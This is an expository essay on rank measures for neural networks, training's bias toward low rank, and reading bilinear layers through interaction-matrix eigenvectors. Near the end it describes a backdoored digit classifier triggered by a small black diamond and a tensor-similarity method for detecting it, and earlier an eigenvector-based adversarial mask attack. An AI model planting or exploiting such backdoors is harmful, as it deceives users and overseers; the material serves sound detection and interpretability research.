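The rank depends on how one divides the inputs into two groups. For example, the function x₁y₁ + … + x₅₀y₅₀ has rank 50 if the x's are separated from the y's, because each of the 50 products has one factor in each group. If the first 25 pairs are separated from the last 25, the rank is only 2, because the function can be written as A·1 + 1·B, where A is the sum of the first 25 products and B is the sum of the last 25.

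Tensor rank extends the idea to three or more groups, and to tables of numbers with three or more indices. It is the smallest number of products, each with one factor per group, that add up to the function or table. The guarantee from Eckart and Young doesn't survive the extension. The function x₁y₁z₂ + x₁y₂z₁ + x₂y₁z₁ needs three products, but the expression

$$\frac{(x_1 + \varepsilon x_2)(y_1 + \varepsilon y_2)(z_1 + \varepsilon z_2) - x_1 y_1 z_1}{\varepsilon}$$

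uses only two and gets as close to it as one likes when ε is small enough. There is therefore no best approximation of rank two, because a smaller ε always improves on the last one.

One can also measure directly how far a network's rank can be lowered before its accuracy falls too far. Zerihun made low-rank copies of an image classifier by replacing every linear map in the attention and feed-forward blocks with a product of two thin matrices, all of the same rank r. He tried 16 values of r between 2 and 256. At rank 32 the copy classified 69.46 per cent of images correctly, compared with 73.35 per cent for the original. Copies trained in the usual way, to match only the original's output probabilities, reached between 56.91 and 61.24 per cent. These were all below 85 per cent of the original's accuracy, theQthreshold that marks the lower end of his effective-rank region. He also used only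 one random seed and one dataset, so the range of about 16 to 34 is best read as an upper estimate for that classifier on that task.

### One function, several ranks

The squared length of a vector with 100 entries shows how far apart these definitions can be:

$$f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_{100}^2.$$

| Measure | Value for the squared length |
|---|---|
| Jacobian rank | 1 |
| Bottleneck rank | 1 |
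| Separation rank, first 50 entries against last 50 | 2 |
| Rank of the interaction matrix | 100 |
| Index rank, isotropic inputs | 100 |

The Jacobian is the single row (2x₁, …, 2x₁₀₀), and a matrix with one row can't have a rank above 1. The bottleneck rank is 1 because the first function can compute the whole answer and hand it on as one number. (Strictly, Jacot defines this rank only for functions made of finitely many linear pieces, but any such approximation to the squared length also scores 1.)

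Write x and y for the two halves of the input. The separation rank is at most 2, because f(x, y) = ‖x‖² · 1 + 1 · ‖y‖² is a sum of two products. It can't be 1, because if f were a single product g(x)h(y), then f(0, 0) = 0 would mean that g(0) or h(0) is zero. f would then be zero whenever that half of the input was zero, but f is positive if the other half is nonzero.

The interaction matrix is the symmetric Q for which f = xᵀQx. Here it is the identity, which has rank 100. The gradient is 2x, so if the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one, the expected gradient outer product is four times the identity. All 100 eigenvalues are equal, so every effective-rank formula in the previous section also gives 100.

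Anyone who can square and add can understand this function completely, but neither the scores of 100 nor the scores of 1 reflect that. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, no function with a single output can have a Jacobian or bottleneck rank above 1, so a network that outputs the probability of a tumour in a scan has the same rank as the squared length. The function is simple because the two halves contribute independently, and the separation rank of 2 comes closest to describing that.

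### Why training often produces low rank

Huh and colleagues observed that activations in deeper networks tended to have lower effective rank, and called this the "low-rank simplicity bias". They drew 4,096 random settings of the weights for small networks of 1 to 16 layers, each 32 units wide, and computed the Gram matrix for 256 random inputs. Depth lowered the effective rank even before training. They then trained networks to zero error on data from a linear function of known rank. Training moved the effective rank towards the true rank, but deeper networks still ended with a lower effective rank than shallower ones. Networks with four or eight layers did better on new data than both shallower and deeper ones.

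The effect appeared with six different nonlinearities. In linear networks, it also appeared under several training algorithms, including random search, which doesn't use gradients. Huh and colleagues therefore conjectured that the layered design itself causes the effect, because a larger share of all possible weight settings gives low-rank activations as depth increases. They report the entropy without taking its exponential, so their plotted range for trained networks, about 1.4 to 2.2, corresponds to roughly 4 to 9 directions.

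Weight decay gives a second reason, and here there is a theory. Weight decay is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which many training recipes include. Among all the ways to fit the data, it favours those that a network can implement with small weights. For a linear network of L layers that together compute a matrix A with singular values σᵢ, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is

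$$L\sum_i \sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

With two layers, a direction with singular value 0.01 adds a hundredth as much to the penalty as a direction with singular value 1. With 20 layers, it adds 0.01^{0.1}, or 63 per cent, as much. As depth grows, all directions with non-zero singular values add nearly the same amount, so the penalty per layer approaches the number of these directions, which is the rank.

Jacot extended the result to nonlinear networks. As the number of layers grows, the smallest possible penalty per layer approaches a value between the function's Jacobian rank and its bottleneck rank. If the bottleneck rank is k, a very deep network can compress the input to k numbers in its early layers, copy them unchanged through the middle layers and compute the output at the end. Copying k numbers takes k weights equal to 1, so each middle layer adds k to the penalty. Nearly all the layers in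 a deep enough network are middle layers, so the average penalty per layer approaches k, which makes the bottleneck rank an upper limit.

This argument assumes that copying numbers from one layer to the next adds to the weight penalty. Most modern networks, including transformers, are residual, meaning that each layer adds its result to its input, so numbers can pass through unchanged without adding to the penalty. In *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, Boix-Adsera (2025) worked out which weights minimise the penalty in deep linear residual networks. He found that the resulting penalty lies between the rank and the sum of the singular values. He concludes that deep nonlinear residual networks also tend towards a low bottleneck rank, but only with appropriate training settings.

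Depth can also favour low rank without weight decay. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a simplified classifier that treats each example's activations as free parameters and uses several linear layers to turn them into class scores. Such a network can always lower its training loss by increasing its scores, so training favours the arrangement that produces the largest scores from weights of a given size.

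For the same spectral energy per matrix, lower-rank matrices can give a larger product. A matrix with r equal singular values and a spectral energy of 1 has singular values of 1/√r, so multiplying L + 1 such matrices along matching directions gives an overall size of r^{−L/2}. With ten classes, the most symmetrical arrangement of the scores has rank 9. For L = 4, its size is 1/81, while a rank-2 arrangement has size 1/4, about 20 times as large.

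The rank-2 arrangement places the ten classes at the corners of a regular decagon. Neighbouring classes are 36 degrees apart, compared with about 96 degrees between every pair in the rank-9 arrangement. Garrod and colleagues say this trades discrimination for confidence, and suggest that the low-rank solutions may generalise worse. But Huh and colleagues say that on natural data the low-rank solutions are often the ones that generalise well. Both may be right, because Huh and colleagues measured hidden activations, while the 2026 theory is about class scores. Even so, low rank is not a reliable sign of a good solution.

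Depth doesn't make low rank inevitable either. Garrod and colleagues trained their ten-class model from five random starting points at each depth, and the effective rank of the scores fell as depth increased. But they proved that in wide enough networks, random initial weights lead early training towards the higher-rank arrangement.

### When low rank means lost information

A network that gives the same activations for every input has a Gram matrix of rank one, the lowest possible. By that measure it is as simple as a network can be, but its activations contain no information about the input. Researchers call such a loss of dimensions representation collapse.

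Classifiers show a milder and useful form called neural collapse, in which the activations for all examples of a class move towards a single point late in training. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) shows how this produces low-rank weights. The gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update a weight matrix, is a sum of one term per example. Each term is a column of error signals times a row of the layer's inputs, so it has rank one. If all examples of a class have the same activations, their terms share a row and add up to another matrix of rank one. With K classes, the whole gradient therefore has rank at most K. When training with weight decay settles, the decay exactly balances the gradient, so the weight matrix is proportional to the gradient and also has rank at most K.

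If the examples of a class are close together but not identical, the weight matrix is only close to rank K. Zangrando and colleagues bound its distance from rank K by a constant times the spread within the clusters, divided by the strength of the weight decay. In their experiments, four-layer networks trained on ten artificial clusters had weight matrices of essentially rank 10 once the clusters were tight enough. They also trained ten-layer networks from 100 random starting points on 200 images of handwritten digits. The spread within the classes shrank towards zero in every run, and the ranks were close to 10.

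In these networks, the rank of the collapsed layers therefore reflects little more than the number of labels. Earlier layers have already separated the digits, and the collapsed layers pass the result along, so understanding all ten directions would not explain how the network recognises a digit. The rank can also be lower than the number of labels. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) constructs solutions for K classes whose intermediate layers have a rank on the order of √K, and shows that with weight decay and enough depth, these solutions have a lower training loss than neural collapse.

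The training procedure can also lower the rank for reasons that have little to do with the task. Most training algorithms compute each step from a small batch of examples, and a batch of B examples gives a gradient of rank at most B. Weight decay shrinks what earlier steps contributed. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues report in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* that the bias towards low rank grows stronger with smaller batches and higher learning rates (larger training steps). Two networks trained on the same data could therefore differ in rank because they used different batch sizes. However, Zangrando and colleagues note that the earlier bounds based on batch size become uninformative when batches are very large.

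### Two perfect networks with different ranks

In *The Grokked Illusion* (July 2026), Zhang, Chan and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 67, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 67. They trained one with AdamW, a standard algorithm, and found the other with a sampling method from physics that favours solutions occupying a large volume in the space of possible weights. Both networks had weights of the same overall size and answered every test question correctly.

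Zhang and colleagues then trained both networks further, on the original examples plus 500 new ones with random inputs and labels, until each had memorised them all. The AdamW network's accuracy on the original test questions fell to about 75 per cent, while the sampled network still scored about 95 per cent. The gap was smaller when the new examples resembled the old task. After learning addition modulo 37, the networks scored about 97 and 100 per cent respectively.

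The network that forgot less had a much higher effective rank in most of its weight matrices, by Roy and Vetterli's formula:

| Weight matrix, before the extra training | AdamW | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, query | 2.2 | 96.8 |
| Attention, key | 7.2 | 97.4 |
| Attention, value | 33.6 | 84.2 |
| Feed-forward, input | 48.1 | 116.1 |
| Feed-forward, output | 33.7 | 116.6 |
| Embedding | 63.8 | 68.7 |

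Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra directions act as a buffer, letting a network absorb new information without overwriting the old. They call the evidence correlational, and it comes from one trained network of each kind, since the study's ten random seeds varied only the extra training. A random 128 × 128 matrix would have an effective rank of about 102, and the sampled network's query and key matrices come close to that. Another possible explanation is therefore that these matrices contain many directions the task never needed, which may or may not be what protects the network.

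"Robustness" here means keeping old knowledge during further training, rather than withstanding random noise added to the weights or small malicious changes to the input. Zhang and colleagues didn't test random noise. For malicious changes, they cite earlier work in which lower rank went with greater robustness.

The query matrices matter more for interpretability than the forgetting does. The query matrix has an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the other, though both networks give the same answers on the test questions. So the task alone doesn't determine effective rank, and a low value can't show that the task is simple. The AdamW network's query matrix may well be easier to study, since a researcher would have about two directions to examine, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try to explain how either network reaches its answers.

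### Rank one can still be a lookup table

Huh and colleagues claimed that the activations are simple, and explicitly did not claim this of the function. A construction in Jacot's paper shows why the difference matters. The inputs in any finite training set can be projected onto a line so that no two land on the same spot, and a function along that line can then give the right output at each spot. This function fits the training data perfectly and has bottleneck rank 1, but it is only a list of answers sorted by position. Jacot proves that with weight decay and enough layers, the best solution to the training problem has approximately rank one, even when the function that generated the data has a higher rank. With more data, it takes more layers for this to happen, which leaves a range of depths at which training can recover the true rank.

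Parkinson and colleagues generated 32 training samples from a function of two inputs, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), which has index rank 2. A network with one hidden layer can compute it with a penalty of 2, on a scale based on the size of the weights. Among functions of index rank 1 that fit the same samples, the lowest penalty they found was about 287.5. Samples with very different outputs can land side by side when projected onto a single line, so the rank-1 function has to rise and fall steeply between them. Most people would find the rank-2 function far easier to understand. Yet Parkinson and colleagues prove that with enough linear layers added before the hidden layer, the rank-1 function has the smaller penalty under weight decay.

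This never happened in their experiments, which used artificial data with 20 inputs whose outputs depended on only one or two weighted sums, and networks with at most nine layers. With a little noise in the training labels and a well-chosen depth, the trained networks' effective index rank almost always matched the number of weighted sums. The extra linear layers also improved accuracy on new data, including inputs from a wider range than the training data, and brought the directions the networks used closer to the true ones.

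An index rank of 1 or 2 means that one or two weighted sums of the inputs determine the output, so a researcher can plot the whole function as a curve or a surface and see whether it is a smooth rule or a jagged set of memorised answers. A bottleneck rank of 1 does not allow this. Even with a low index rank, the researcher still has to work out what the weighted sums mean. Parkinson and colleagues used 20 artificial inputs and could check the sums against the known truth, but there is no known truth to check against for a network trained on photographs or text.

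## Reading a bilinear layer through its eigenvectors

A bilinear layer is one of the few nonlinear parts of a network for which a single matrix describes exactly how an output depends on the input. The eigenvalues of that matrix therefore describe the function the layer computes, as well as its weights.

Sharkey (2023) proposed using such layers for interpretability in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. Shazeer had already tried them in 2020, in transformers of about 120 million parameters, and found that they did at least as well as standard layers of the same size.

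Sharkey started from what goes wrong with a standard layer. Replacing negative sums with zero amounts to multiplying each weighted sum by a switch that is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. To explain the output, a researcher has to explain the switches, but the only general way to find their settings is to run the layer and look. A bilinear layer puts a second set of weighted sums in place of the switches:

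$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each multiplier is now a weighted sum of the inputs, so a researcher can read it off the weights.

Sharkey hoped this would help with superposition. A large network may have far more features than anyone could list, but if a layer builds them all from products of pairs of simpler features, understanding how it builds them may be enough. Similarly, a programmer can understand a program from its code without listing every possible run.

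### One matrix for each output

Write w_a and v_a for row a of W and V. The layer's hidden unit a outputs the product of two weighted sums, which multiplies out to

$$(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = \sum_{j,k} w_{aj}\,v_{ak}\,x_j x_k = x^T (w_a v_a^T)\, x.$$

The entry in row j and column k of the matrix w_a v_aᵀ is the weight on the product of inputs j and k, which is why Pearce and colleagues call it an interaction matrix. A further matrix usually mixes the hidden units into the layer's outputs. If some output, such as the score for the digit 5, gives hidden unit a the weight c_a, then its interaction matrix is the weighted sum

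$$M = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^T.$$

The smallest interesting case has one hidden unit that multiplies the first input by the second. Its output is x₁x₂ and its interaction matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Moving the 1 to the opposite corner would give the same output, since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁. In general the entries (j, k) and (k, j) both multiply x_j x_k, so only their sum matters, and one can replace each of them with their average:

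$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^T).$$

The discarded part, ½(M − Mᵀ), is antisymmetric, meaning that each entry is the negative of the entry in the mirror position. Each such pair cancels, so this part contributes nothing to the output for any input.

Replacing M with its symmetric part Q leaves the function unchanged but can change the rank. In the example, M has rank one, while Q has rank two, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The replacement can also lower the rank. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) has rank two, but its symmetric part is zero, so a layer with that interaction matrix outputs zero for every input. The effective rank of M can therefore be misleading, and the effective rank of Q is the one to report.

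A single hidden unit gives Q the eigenvalues

$$\frac{w \cdot v \,\pm\, \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}{2},$$

one positive and one negative unless w and v lie along the same line. With h hidden units, Q can have rank up to 2h, or up to the number of inputs if that is smaller. Nothing in the design of a layer with as many hidden units as inputs makes Q low-rank, so if a few eigenvalues dominate after training, training produced that.

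### Squares that do not mix

In terms of Q's eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, the output is

$$x^T Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (q_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Each term takes the dot product of the input with a single eigenvector, squares it and multiplies it by the corresponding eigenvalue. A layer with 512 inputs has 131,328 possible products of two inputs, including the square of each input, but the sum above has at most 512 terms. Truncation keeps the k terms with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value.

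That the terms do not interact means only that one can compute them separately and add them up. They can still cancel. For the product of two inputs the decomposition is

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

and on the input (10, 0) the two terms are 25 and −25. Someone who looked only at the first eigenvector would expect a large output where there is none.

Squaring also removes the sign of the overlap between the input and the eigenvector, so an input and its exact negative give the same term. The eigenvector's sign is therefore arbitrary, and only the eigenvalue's sign determines whether the term raises or lowers the output. If the eigenvector has positive and negative regions, an input that overlaps strongly with only one of them gives a large term, but an input that overlaps equally with both gives a term near zero. Pearce and colleagues compare this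 to an exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

A layer of this kind can only weigh pairs of inputs. Adding a constant to each weighted sum lets it use single inputs as well. This is equivalent to appending an extra input that always equals 1, so the same algebra applies to the longer input.

### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Their networks had a linear map from the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear map to the ten class scores. They computed Q for each score and translated the eigenvectors back into pixels, so that each could be viewed as an image.

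For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors showed the 5's horizontal top stroke in two positions, and the next two showed its bottom part. The negative eigenvectors were less intuitive, but generally showed features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. On the clothing images, the leading eigenvectors highlighted edges, such as the edges of the gap between trouser legs.

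These descriptions come from looking at the pictures, but Pearce and colleagues also measured how similar the eigenvectors were across networks trained from five random starting points. They compared the top eigenvector for each digit by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the size of the network. That still leaves an angle of roughly 26 to 37 degrees, but unrelated directions in several hundred dimensions would be close to perpendicular, so the networks clearly learned similar patterns.

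A few eigenvectors were also enough to classify well. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, used a network 300 dimensions wide. Keeping ten eigenvectors per digit, positive and negative together, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the drop shrank exponentially as more were kept. The later paper reported a drop of about 0.01 per cent with only a handful kept. However, accuracy only measures how often the right digit has the highest score, so it can stay the same even if all ten scores have changed.

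The earlier paper also contains an example of cancellation. The three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which 4s have and 1s don't, so the two terms probably cancel on 4s. Someone who saw only the positive eigenvector and those three images would conclude that the network mistakes 4s for 1s.

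Negative terms can also decide a classification. Pearce and colleagues traced how the network classified one badly drawn 5. The positive terms were about equally large for 5, 6 and 8, but the negative terms lowered the score for 5 much less than the other scores, so the network got it right.

### Cleaner pictures, more of them

Without regularisation (measures during training that discourage overfitting), the eigenvectors had large values on pixels near the edge of the image, which digits rarely reach. A researcher can see this sign of overfitting in the weights without running the network. Adding random noise to the training images removed the large values near the edge and made the eigenvectors look much more like digits.

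It is less clear whether the noise also lowered the rank. Pearce and colleagues write in the main text that it did, but their appendix reports the opposite. There they measured the number of important eigenvectors with the Hill number of order 2, computed from the absolute values of Q's eigenvalues. Input noise increased this number, and weight decay reduced it. The appendix is the better evidence because it reports an explicit measure.

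If the appendix is right, lower rank did not come with more readable eigenvectors. Noise made the eigenvectors easier to read but increased the number of important ones. Weight decay left the eigenvectors much as they were while reducing the number of important eigenvalues. It still saves work, as Pearce and colleagues point out, because it removes a long tail of small terms that someone would otherwise have to check.

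Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels in each direction also raised the rank. The networks then had several eigenvectors with the same pattern in different places. A person would think of a stroke that can appear anywhere as one idea, but the layer needs a separate direction for each position.

### A planted rule and an attack

Nobody knows in advance what the right explanation is for how a network classifies digits. For a stricter test, Pearce and colleagues used a task from a public interpretability challenge, in which a network had to learn a hidden rule about MNIST images. The rule was to answer "true" if an image closely resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or that picture with light and dark exchanged.

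Earlier researchers had worked out the rule from the challenge's own network, using the training data and a hint. The eigenvector method does not apply to that network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear one on the same task. They decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the others at or near zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue was a picture of the target, and its term alone was enough to do the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues fitted quirks of the training images and disappeared under stronger regularisation.

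The method succeeded here without any data, but this is close to its best case. A rule that treats a pattern and its reverse alike is almost exactly a squared weighted sum, which is what a single eigenvector term computes. The experiment shows that the decomposition recovers a rule of that form, and gives less reason to expect it to recover rules of other forms.

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to attack the digit classifier, designing a faint mask to push the network towards a chosen digit when added to any image. Eigenvectors for different digits are not perpendicular to one another, so using one directly as the mask could raise the scores of several digits. To avoid this, they computed the masks with a pseudoinverse, which gives, for each eigenvector in a set, a mask that overlaps with that eigenvector and none of the others.

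The masks lowered accuracy much more than randomly rearranged copies of them did, and the errors shifted towards the chosen digit. This worked even on a network trained with noise. In an unregularised network, a mask confined to the rarely used outer pixels was enough. Since nobody optimised the masks or ran the network to make them, the result is good evidence that the eigenvectors causally affect the output. However, the masks did not look like digits, even when the eigenvectors used to make them did.

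### Features in language models

Unlike a classifier, a layer in the middle of a language model has no class scores to use as natural output directions, so Pearce and colleagues trained SAEs on the layer's output and used the SAE features instead. For each feature, they computed Q, kept only the top eigenvectors, and compared the activation computed from those eigenvectors with the feature's actual activation on real text.

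They did this for three transformers with bilinear layers, at about two thirds of each model's depth. One had six layers and 33 million parameters and was trained on short children's stories. The other two were trained on web text; one had 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 335 million. The correlation between the approximation and the true activation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and was above 0.75 for most features with two. In one example, which they say they picked by hand, two eigenvectors largely account for a feature that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

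A correlation of 0.65 means that the approximation accounts for 0.65², or about 42 per cent, of the variance in a feature's activation, and a correlation of 0.75 means 56 per cent. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so an approximation that is always half the true value has a correlation of 1. Pearce and colleagues' phrase "surprisingly low-rank" is a fair description of features that respond to text of every kind, but one eigenvector still leaves more than half of the variation in a typical feature unexplained.

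They also computed these correlations only on inputs where the feature was active, on the grounds that small activations are mostly noise and large ones matter more. But an SAE feature is inactive on most inputs, and an explanation of it should cover those too. An approximation could match the large activations well and still wrongly predict activity on many inputs, and these correlations would not reveal the error.

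Another experiment raises a question about what the low rank belongs to. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the largest model, each for twice as long as the last, and measured the correlation with two eigenvectors:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation, two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Reconstruction error of the SAE | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

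The language model's weights were identical in all five cases. Only the output directions changed, and they hardly improved by the usual measure of SAE quality, yet the share of variance that two eigenvectors explain rose from about 3 per cent to about 35. One can take this as encouraging, since better-trained features may lie closer to the directions the layer uses, and the correlation was still rising at the end. But it also means that low rank depends on which output directions a researcher examines as well as on the layer itself, and a poorly trained SAE can make the same weights look far more complicated.

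### Where the output directions come from

Pearce and colleagues describe this dependence as a limitation of the method. Because the SAE is fitted to data, the analysis of a deep model depends on that data as well as the model's weights.

The choice of direction matters even in a small model. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues studied how a one-layer language model predicts the word "swim". The first eigenvectors they found were about grammar and would have suited any verb. They then subtracted the average direction for nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb". This gave an equally exact decomposition of the same layer, but with eigenvectors about swimming. One positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals, and one negative eigenvector responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain, puddles and baths.

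To avoid having to choose outputs, one can flatten all the interaction matrices into a single matrix, with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, and apply the SVD. For the digit classifier, the leading output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. Pearce and colleagues did not find the results much easier to interpret than the separate decompositions for each digit.

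The other limitation Pearce and colleagues state is that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning. Because of the square, one eigenvector can easily hold two patterns, one in its positive region and one in its negative region. Some eigenvectors for the digit 1, for example, combine strokes at two different slants. The top positive eigenvector for "swim" responded both to phrases like "love to" and to people putting on clothes, and the clothing makes sense only because "swim" is also the beginning of "swimsuit". Pearce and colleagues expect further trouble when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular.

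Sharkey anticipated some of this in a 2023 note, which suggested singular vectors as the most obvious candidates for a layer's basic directions. But Sharkey called any choice somewhat arbitrary, because a linear map does not single out one set of directions, and added that directions chosen using data, so that they vary independently of one another, might work better.

### Deeper networks

The decomposition is exact for one layer. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg extended it to a two-layer digit classifier by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction of the first and decomposing again. For each digit, the second layer typically had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue. The positive one corresponded to sharp strokes that belong to the digit, and the negative one to vague outlines of the same digit, which counted against it. They guess that this helps the network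 reject near misses, because a shape that only roughly resembles a 6 matches the vague outline but not the sharp strokes.

The number of pieces grows quickly with each layer. With a width of 300, one layer has up to 300 eigenvectors per output, two layers have 90,000 and three have 27 million. The authors did not expect this approach to reach large models without improvements.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a more efficient method for stacks of bilinear layers. Their algorithm ranks the hidden dimensions by importance across the whole stack. This exposes low-rank structure that spans several layers and lets them compress the network. They used small models and expect deeper ones to contain interactions across many layers that will be harder to interpret.

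Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, also has to change. A standard transformer compares each word with the earlier ones and uses a function called softmax to turn the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. Softmax is not a polynomial, so the same algebra doesn't work on it. Bilinear attention instead computes two sets of comparison scores and multiplies them entry by entry. With bilinear layers and bilinear attention, nearly everything in the transformer becomes multiplication and addition.

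Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, used this to compare whole networks. The weights of such a network together define one very large table of coefficients, the counterpart of Q for many layers. As with Q, only the symmetric part affects the output. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity between two such tables after correcting for symmetry. It equals 1 only if the two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. An algorithm calculates it one layer at a time, without writing out either table.

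They tested the measure on an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it classify any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The attack worked 96 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images did not reveal it. To compare measures, they took checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from before and after the backdoor, and calculated how much more similar checkpoints from the same period were than checkpoints from different periods. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a gap of 0.09. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the score for 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that requires knowing the trigger.

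They also applied tensor similarity to a two-layer attention-only language model and found clear stages in its training that other measures showed less clearly. These results don't depend on low rank, and they don't explain what a network computes. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components responsible for it. By 2026, exact algebraic methods for whole networks were therefore more advanced than methods for understanding what those networks compute.

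### Models with gates

Switching to bilinear layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters and found that a bilinear layer did about as well as the layer most current models use. A model that also replaced softmax attention needed about 4 per cent more data to reach the same loss. Riggs cautions that the bilinear attention had extra parameters and that smaller models did much worse, and estimates the overall effect at anywhere from 15 per cent worse to 10 per cent better. Nobody has shown that the result holds for models hundreds of times larger.

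Most deployed language models use a gated layer called SwiGLU, which looks almost the same:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot \mathrm{swish}(Vx), \qquad \mathrm{swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}.$$

With β = 0 this is a bilinear layer, apart from a factor of one half. At the usual setting, β = 1, no interaction matrix can describe the layer exactly, because any function of the form xᵀQx has the same value for x and −x, and the gated layer does not. For example, if both of a hidden unit's weighted sums are 3 for an input x, a bilinear unit outputs 9 for both x and −x, while the gated unit outputs about 8.6 for x and 0.4 for −x. One could fit a Q that is roughly right for some range of inputs, but its eigenvectors would describe the fit, and the error of that fit could not be determined from the weights alone.

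Pearce and colleagues instead tried to convert an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually lowered β to zero while continuing to train the model. After 400 million words and word fragments of text, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had kept its gates. The gap was still shrinking, and they expected longer training to narrow it further. However, the converted model's eigenvectors may not explain the original model, because two models with similar losses can compute their answers differently.

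In their survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) counted only three substantive studies that use tensors for interpretability, including the one by Pearce and colleagues. Another of the three, TensorLens, covers a whole standard transformer, but the tensor it uses to describe the model changes with each input. Each input therefore has its own spectrum, and no single spectrum describes the model.

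Attention scores in a standard transformer are already bilinear. Before softmax, an attention head scores a pair of words by multiplying the vector for one word, a fixed matrix and the vector for the other. Since the two vectors differ, the antisymmetric part of the matrix matters here, and it allows the first word to attend strongly to the second even if the second does not attend strongly to the first. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) summarised each such matrix from trained language models as a point in a three-dimensional space and found that the points gather near those of rank-one matrices. This is weak evidence of low effective rank in models people actually use, because matrices with quite different spectra may share a point.

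O'Desky also proves that for almost every choice of weights, the symmetric part of a head's matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, with the rest equal to zero. This is because the product of two different weighted sums equals one square minus another, as in x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Someone who interprets a head through these eigenvectors should therefore expect to miss half of the directions that affect the score if they look only at those that raise it.

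## Why few dominant eigenvalues could make a shorter explanation

Low rank could make an explanation shorter because it leaves fewer numbers to write down. A symmetric matrix with 512 rows has 131,328 free entries, one for each product of two inputs. If two of its eigenvalues dominate, a researcher can write down only those two and their eigenvectors, which takes 2 × (1 + 512) = 1,026 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. To see how a bilinear layer scores the digit 5, the researcher could then look at two pictures, each weighted by its eigenvalue, instead of a weight for every pair of inputs.

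This saving helps only if the two terms give nearly the same output as the whole matrix. For a single bilinear layer, a little algebra shows how large the difference can be.

### An error bound for every input

Write Q_k for the matrix truncated after k terms. The error is the rest of the sum:

$$x^TQx - x^TQ_kx = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

No dropped eigenvalue is larger in absolute value than the first of them, λₖ₊₁. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, so the squares (qᵢ · x)² over all of them add up to the squared length of x. Therefore

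$$\left|x^TQx - x^TQ_kx\right| \le |\lambda_{k+1}|\,\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

Unlike Eckart and Young's theorem, this bound applies to the output. It holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. It also doesn't depend on how many terms are dropped, so dropping 510 eigenvalues of 0.01 causes no more error in the worst case than dropping one. An input along the first dropped eigenvector reaches the bound.

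How useful the bound is depends on the inputs. Suppose the two kept eigenvalues are 10 and 8, and the other 510 are 0.01 in size, half of them negative. Suppose also that the 512 coordinates of each input are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The squared length of an input is then about 512, so the bound allows an error of up to about 5.12, while the two kept terms add up to 18 on average. The guarantee is this weak, even though the kept eigenvalues are about a thousand times larger than the dropped ones, because only about 2/512 of the input's squared length lies along the two kept directions. The bound covers the worst case, in which all the rest lies along a single dropped direction, but this almost never happens. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, the dropped terms mostly cancel, and the error has a standard deviation of about 0.32.

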